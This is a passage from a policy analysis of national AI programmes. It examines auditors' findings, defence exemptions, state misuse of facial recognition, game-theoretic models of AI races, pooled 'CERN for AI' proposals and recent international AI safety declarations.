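Many countries instead rely on older regulators, such as financial supervisors, which already have power over the companies they oversee and can act quickly. But those companies usually have to report only the kinds of event that the older laws were written to cover, such as a data breach or a service failure. The benefits model in the earlier example could give thousands of wrong answers without causing either.

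A state can also hold developers to account more than its laws suggest. The study lists no binding provisions for Japan, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Under Japan's guideline for government purchases of generative AI, systems should be checked before release and again after a major update. Other governments could copy this, since a state that buys from a developer it supports can refuse to pay for an untested model.

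The study is a working draft and covers deliberately chosen jurisdictions, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. Its four categories are based partly on EU law, which makes the EU look more complete. The study does not compare supported developers with others, so it cannot show favouritism. It does suggest that a government rarely needs to make exceptions for a developer it supports, because there are few binding rules.

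### What auditors have found

Parliaments and auditors can ask what a programme achieved even where no regulator has power over its models, as the European Court of Auditors did in a May 2024 report. The auditors found poor coordination, weak monitoring of EU-funded projects and investment without clear numerical goals, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission's AI policy*. Research Professional News' *Audit finds EU has not kept up with other global powers* quotes them as saying that the EU had so far had "little success in developing Europe's AI ecosystem". They also considered the investment targets outdated and vague, according to heise online's *EU Court of Auditors*.

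These criticisms came before the gigafactory tender, which is more precise about computing power and payment. But a poorly monitored project could neglect safety as easily as it could waste money.

France's state auditor, the Cour des comptes, was more positive about national policy in November 2025. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Cour des comptes, 2025) calls in its subtitle for consolidating the policy's successes and widening its scope. The French Sénat puts the cost of the national strategy at €2.4 billion. Antoine Valentin, a member of the lower house, has asked the government how its announcement of €109 billion for AI fits with the auditors' findings (Valentin, in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*). That sum is 45 times the cost of the strategy, and most of it is private investment, which state auditors have much less power to examine.

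An inquiry at the Assemblée nationale also questioned auditors from the Cour des comptes under oath about a separate report on digital sovereignty. It heard that France was struggling to meet its stated ambitions. Such a hearing can embarrass a government, but it cannot compensate anyone or suspend a model.

The UK government assessed its own progress in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* update, which reports that it met 38 of the plan's 50 actions within a year. The total shows how active officials have been, but a new data centre and a better safety test would count equally towards it. In *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026), the National Audit Office promises to challenge poor value for money and help ensure that public bodies use AI safely, ethically and transparently. Its audits could therefore provide an outside check on the government's count.

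Auditors work best when a programme includes a commitment they can measure. For example, if a grant requires a developer to test each major version and publish the results within 60 days, an auditor can check whether the developer met the deadline.

### Exemptions for defence and national security

The AI Act does not apply to systems that suppliers provide exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. South Korea's AI law has a similar exemption for AI used solely for defence or national security. A presidential decree defines the exemption's scope, so the government can change that scope without passing a new law. The Council of Europe's AI treaty also allows exemptions for national security.

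There are good reasons for some secrecy. A public report on how a military system fails would help an enemy, and an intelligence agency cannot tell every person it investigates which software it used. But secrecy also hides mistakes. If a system wrongly flags someone as a threat, that person may never learn that AI was involved, and so cannot challenge the decision.

Schwab and colleagues left defence and national security out of their study because governments often do not publish the rules. They could not have told an unpublished safeguard from a missing one. Their findings do not cover one of the fastest-growing uses of national AI, which includes the systems Britain is buying for its armed forces.

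The words "exclusively" and "solely" limit the exemptions. If a developer sells the same model to an army and a hospital, civilian law still covers the hospital's version. But the army may find a serious fault and keep it secret, so the hospital goes on using a model that another part of the state knows is unsafe. A government could reduce this risk by letting inspectors with security clearance pass on warnings about shared faults without revealing how the army found them.

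### What a state can do with a domestic developer

Supporters of national programmes can reply that a state can more easily hold a domestic developer to account. A court can question a domestic company's staff, order the company to hand over its records, and seize its assets if it refuses to pay a fine. Schwab and colleagues write that countries without a frontier developer usually have to govern models made by companies they cannot license or tax.

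Domestic jurisdiction gives a state a real but limited advantage, because the AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell models in the EU, and most of them want to keep European customers. It helps most with evidence and enforcement. If the benefits model has given wrong answers, investigators need the records of what people asked and what it replied. A ministry that runs a foreign open-weight model on its own machines can keep those records too, but it could not order the foreign developer to explain how it trained the model.

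Public funders could make reporting on model weights and training data a condition of their grants. Chatham House argues that such reporting has helped many national projects learn from each other, and that countries building AI in the public interest are much better off relying on foreign open-source models than on closed ones.

Funders should define "open" precisely, since a developer could meet the EU's condition for free gigafactory time without disclosing its training data. To hold developers to account, funders could also ask for a description of the training data, the safety results for each version and a record of serious incidents.

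Companies will object to some of this. Mensch has said that the AI Act should not force Mistral to reveal business secrets. The funder could instead let a regulator or auditor see sensitive material in confidence and publish only a summary. That would give the public less information than Apertus does, but more than a company is likely to volunteer without such a condition.

### When the state itself misuses AI

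This assumes that the state wants to protect the public and that someone can stop it when it doesn't. If the courts are weak, control over domestic AI may mainly help the government watch its citizens.

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. Police found pictures of his protest online and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. In Glukhin v. Russia (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition to identify him and then to locate him.

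The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. Russian law placed hardly any limits on when police could use the technology and did not require a judge's permission. Russia was no longer a member of the Council of Europe by the time of the ruling, so the court had little practical power over it.

The case concerned facial recognition, but a general-purpose model that can read millions of messages or describe thousands of hours of video would make this kind of policing much cheaper. Foreign suppliers are not a dependable safeguard, since some will sell to any government that pays. But a foreign company can refuse, which would be very difficult for a developer that relies on the state for its money and computing power.

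Better evidence of proper safeguards than public enthusiasm would be a law that requires police to get a judge's permission before using an AI system, records that an independent body can inspect, and a way for people to challenge the system's findings about them. Chatham House cites a 2025 survey in which 80 percent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI products, compared with 34 percent of Americans, but these figures do not show whether either country has such safeguards.

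Democracies can also have gaps in accountability. The AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition, but a government could avoid those restrictions if it could justify treating the same system as purely a matter of national security.

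## Do more national programmes make the world as a whole safer?

More national programmes probably don't make the world much safer or much more dangerous. Most are too far behind the leading developers to affect how fast those developers move or how carefully they test. The effect would be larger if several countries pooled their money and came close to the frontier, because the leaders would then have another serious competitor. A pooled project could still improve safety if it could be more cautious than its rivals and they followed its example.

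### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to be first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk depends only on the winner's choice of *s*.

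Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Abandoning all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If *μ* is 1, that point can make up for any lack of ability, but if *μ* is 5, it covers only a fifth of the range of ability.

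Suppose that no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of seeing a rival win is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and the extra risk in those cases costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

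or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

If each team knows its own ability but not its rivals', it chooses *s* = *c*/*k*, again up to a maximum of 1, where *k* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1. The ablest team always wins. The average risk of disaster is

1 − *nμ* / ((*n* + 1)*k*) when *μ* is less than *k*

*k*^*n* / ((*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*) when *μ* is at least *k*

When *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, *k* is 1.5 with two teams. A team with an ability of 0.9 then chooses a safety level of 0.6 and, if it wins, has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. With five teams, *k* is 3 and the same team chooses a safety level of 0.3, which raises that chance to 70 percent. Averaged over all the abilities the teams might have, the risk of disaster rises from 56 percent with two teams to 72 percent with five.

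When all teams know each other's ability, the leader sets its safety level to its lead over the second-best team, divided by *e*. The table gives the risk in all three cases, with *e* = 0.5.

| What teams know | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 5, two teams | *μ* = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
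| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams never lowers the risk if teams know every team's ability, or if they know no team's ability, including their own. If each team knows only its own ability, adding teams raises the risk when cutting corners on safety helps a lot, and lowers it when ability matters much more. At this level of enmity between teams, five teams are safer than two once *μ*, the importance of ability relative to cutting corners, exceeds about 3.8.

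The reversal happens because only teams with an ability below *k* cut corners. At *μ* = 5, all teams fall below *k* about 9 percent of the time when there are two and 8 percent when there are five. The best of five weak teams also tends to be closer to *k* than the best of two, so it takes less risk. These percentages are illustrations, since nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for AI.

### Do trailing programmes change the leaders' choices?

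The model draws every team's ability from the same range, which poorly describes a field where a few American and Chinese leaders are followed by dozens of programmes one to several years behind. The case in which all teams know each other's ability probably fits best, because published AI models and benchmarks show roughly who is ahead. In that case, if the leader has an ability of 0.9 and its nearest rival 0.7, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. Adding ten national programmes with an ability of 0.2 would not change that, but adding one with an ability of 0.85 would cut it to 0.1.

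How a follower behaves depends on how close it is to the leader and how hostile it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race between two states. In the model, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, while a capable and very hostile follower cuts corners to get ahead. Most countries with programmes are on fairly good terms with at least one producer state, and most are far behind, so they look more like the first kind.

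*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people act in an idealised AI race. In each round, paired players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback. Trailing players tended to choose unsafe development more often than leaders, and an opponent's unsafe choice made a player more likely to do the same.

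That result is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis done after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the effect of a player's position was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of that analysis. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. South Korea responded to a widening gap by planning a much larger programme, but nothing shows that it reduced testing to catch up.

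Economists have built more detailed models of frontier AI companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. This result applies only partly to national programmes, because much of their money would not otherwise have gone to a frontier developer.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three leading labs in the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The main scenario assumes that racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, figures taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a common limit on the computing labs use for capability research would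 stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. The model's results depend heavily on the two assumed figures.

In Gan's model, adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. A national programme would have these effects only if it could realistically win some of the prize.

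A public developer that puts safety first could offer a safer route to advanced AI and encourage private competitors to be more careful, according to UChicago Harris (2026), which summarises a paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Gan is less hopeful about restraint by one lab, because its rivals would only partly match its slowdown. In both models, the leaders have to take the cautious developer seriously as a competitor. Apertus may be a good example of openness, but it does not compete strongly enough to give OpenAI a reason to slow down.

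### Weights, chips and common limits

Programmes are more likely to affect the world through what they release and buy. Most national language models have open weights, which can't be recalled once published, so each new developer is another organisation that can make an irreversible mistake. Suppose each has an independent 5 percent chance of publishing a dangerous model by accident. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent with two developers and 40 percent with ten.

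The calculation matters more for South Korea's planned frontier programme or a pooled project than for another fine-tuned version of Llama. It assumes that developers make mistakes independently. If they shared tests and warned each other about problems, the combined chance would be lower.

More programmes also mean more demand for chips. This could slow the leaders slightly in the short run, because they can't buy a chip that has gone into a public supercomputer. But over several years, the orders help pay for better chips and new factories, which everyone can use. Neither effect is likely to be large, because public clusters are small compared with the leading American sites.

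The effect on international limits is harder to judge. A government that has spent billions on a national developer may resist a rule that would restrict it. Stanford FSI reports that foreign reactions to the June 2026 directive focused more on America's "kill switch" than on the dangerous capabilities that led to it. That makes any limit Washington proposes look like another attempt at control. Stanford FSI adds that wider access to dangerous models could change this if attacks on critical infrastructure led governments to see safety as a national interest.

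### Who gains power, and what they could do with it

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, objects to letting a single company or country make decisions about advanced AI that could affect all of humanity. A government with sole control of advanced AI could also misuse it to undermine democracy at home. Dozens of less capable national models do little to prevent either outcome, because the most powerful systems stay in the same two countries. At most, they reduce a producer state's leverage over other governments by giving those governments a fallback.

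Expertise could make a bigger difference, because an agreement to limit training runs would need inspectors who understand large computing clusters. Belfield describes one possible check, in which auditors send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply suggests that a chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. Engineers who have operated a national supercomputer would be well placed to run or question such checks. If only American and Chinese experts could do so, other governments would have to trust their findings.

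Programmes may also add to a country's bargaining power. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets depend on pre-release safety tests and independent audits. This power would come from their customers rather than their national models, but the threat to shut out an untested model is more believable if hospitals and ministries have an alternative.

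Stanford FSI warns that a country's leverage may work only once, because companies will then look for other suppliers and customers. A standing rule for everyone who wants to enter the market might last longer than a threat against one developer.

### Pooling instead of duplicating

Countries could share one large effort instead of paying for many small ones. Three approaches are under discussion. The entries on testing and on who would control the weights of a "CERN for AI" are inferred from who would own each model and which law would apply.

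| | Shared European computing | "CERN for AI" | Middle-power partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the weights | Whoever trains the model | Probably the new public institution | Member states, through joint governance |
| Testing | The developer, supervised by the AI Office under the AI Act | The institution, with the AI Office supervising models sold in the EU | Probably the project and its members' safety institutes |
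| Costs | EU, national governments and investors | Mainly public, with screened private money | Shared among members |
| Access | Public users get a share, and operators sell the rest | Participating governments and businesses share the benefits | Guaranteed for members |
| Main objection | It shares machines but not a research effort | Secrecy and politics could undermine the CERN model | It may still be too small, or may intensify the race |

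Of the three, only the gigafactories have a tender and committed money. Each developer could still train its own model and keep its methods secret. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens argue in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) that Europe needs one research centre with long-term public commitment, as well as computing sites in many places.

The name "CERN for AI" refers to the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which European countries founded because accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes an AI institution with a single hub for staff and one to five for computing. Like-minded countries outside the EU could take part. The institution would be open "where responsible" and secure "where necessary", and could accept private co-funding after screening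 the investors.

Supporters of a CERN for AI disagree about how closely it should follow CERN's model. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists attributes that a confederation of European AI laboratories considers essential to CERN's success. They include an international treaty, stable long-term money and purely public funding, which the think tank's proposal would not have. Private money could make the project affordable, but investors would want a say in what it published and when.

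Belfield doubts that the comparison with CERN works at all for frontier AI, which has far more military uses than particle physics. CERN brought rivals together, whereas an AI laboratory would have to guard its weights against theft by other states, possibly including some that wanted to join. A less ambitious project devoted to safety research could share more. But the Commission's scientific advisers proposed a version meant to help academics use AI in research, and Science|Business reports that critics called it too narrow and spread out, with no concrete budget.

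Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that middle powers should build frontier models together. Their economic argument is that training costs the same however many countries use the model, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users. They project that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion. If ten countries split this equally, each would pay $660 million, plus the cost of its own inference.

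The paper's estimates already look optimistic. It projected that the leading cluster of 2028 would cost $20.6 billion. At about $38 billion per gigawatt, the largest American sites had passed that by 2026, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same costs. The paper also expected five gigafactories to deliver more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the EU has yet to choose a single winner. By the paper's figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had only about 7 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in October 2025.

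Recruiting staff might be easier than raising money. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. Some would presumably move for good pay and a project they believed in. But the figure includes people who left long ago, many of whom may not want to return.

Merging ten national programmes that are all far behind would not reduce the number of teams at the front, and would add one if the merged project succeeded. Pooling could therefore work against the aim of Armstrong and colleagues, who recommend merging teams because fewer teams usually means less risk. By the rough formula given earlier, a partnership with half of a frontier budget would start only about four months behind. That is close enough to worry the leaders, so the partners would need to agree on safety rules before they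 started, while they were under less pressure to win.

Belfield prefers a joint project of American companies and allied governments that would eventually absorb the remaining projects, so it would not add a competitor. He ranks it above purely private or national projects on safety, legitimacy and three other criteria, second on security, and last on feasibility. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries get technology and early access according to what they pay. After June 2026, allies would want a firmer guarantee than that. Belfield describes chips that start a training run only when every party has approved it. These would give each partner a veto over training, but not necessarily over who could use the finished model.

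### What governments with programmes have signed

Governments with national programmes have supported controls on frontier AI in principle, but the commitments known so far concern testing and emergencies more than the pace of AI development. By mid-October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Norway and Finland led the statement, and that Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it. This is some evidence against the fear that countries with programmes will refuse common limits, though calling for action requires little of them.

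Britain did not sign. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised in his speech to the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead on a global AI agreement, and Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. The government is also considering a law that would require companies to report serious AI incidents.

On 9 November, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, ten companies joined them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Mistral and Cohere, both national champions, thus accepted the same commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed,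 and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises.

The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, calls for advanced AI to be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Canada is pursuing both safety and wider access at home too. Eleven days before the declaration, its prime minister, Mark Carney, was in Montreal to make an announcement on the country's digital sovereignty in AI.

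The United States has taken a different route with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan expects it not to slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much as before from moving faster.

A rule that slowed only the leaders would suit most governments with programmes, since a programme one year behind could catch up during a one-year pause, but the leaders would have good reason to object. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint between a leading and a following country, assumes that the follower closes a fixed share of the gap every month by picking up the leader's advances, and that it learns about safety only half as fast. If the share were 5 percent and the leader stood still, the gap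 would shrink by almost half in a year even if the follower did no research. The United States and China would therefore probably insist that limits also apply to countries catching up. Norway could accept that easily, but the UAE, which plans a 5-gigawatt campus, would have much more to give up.
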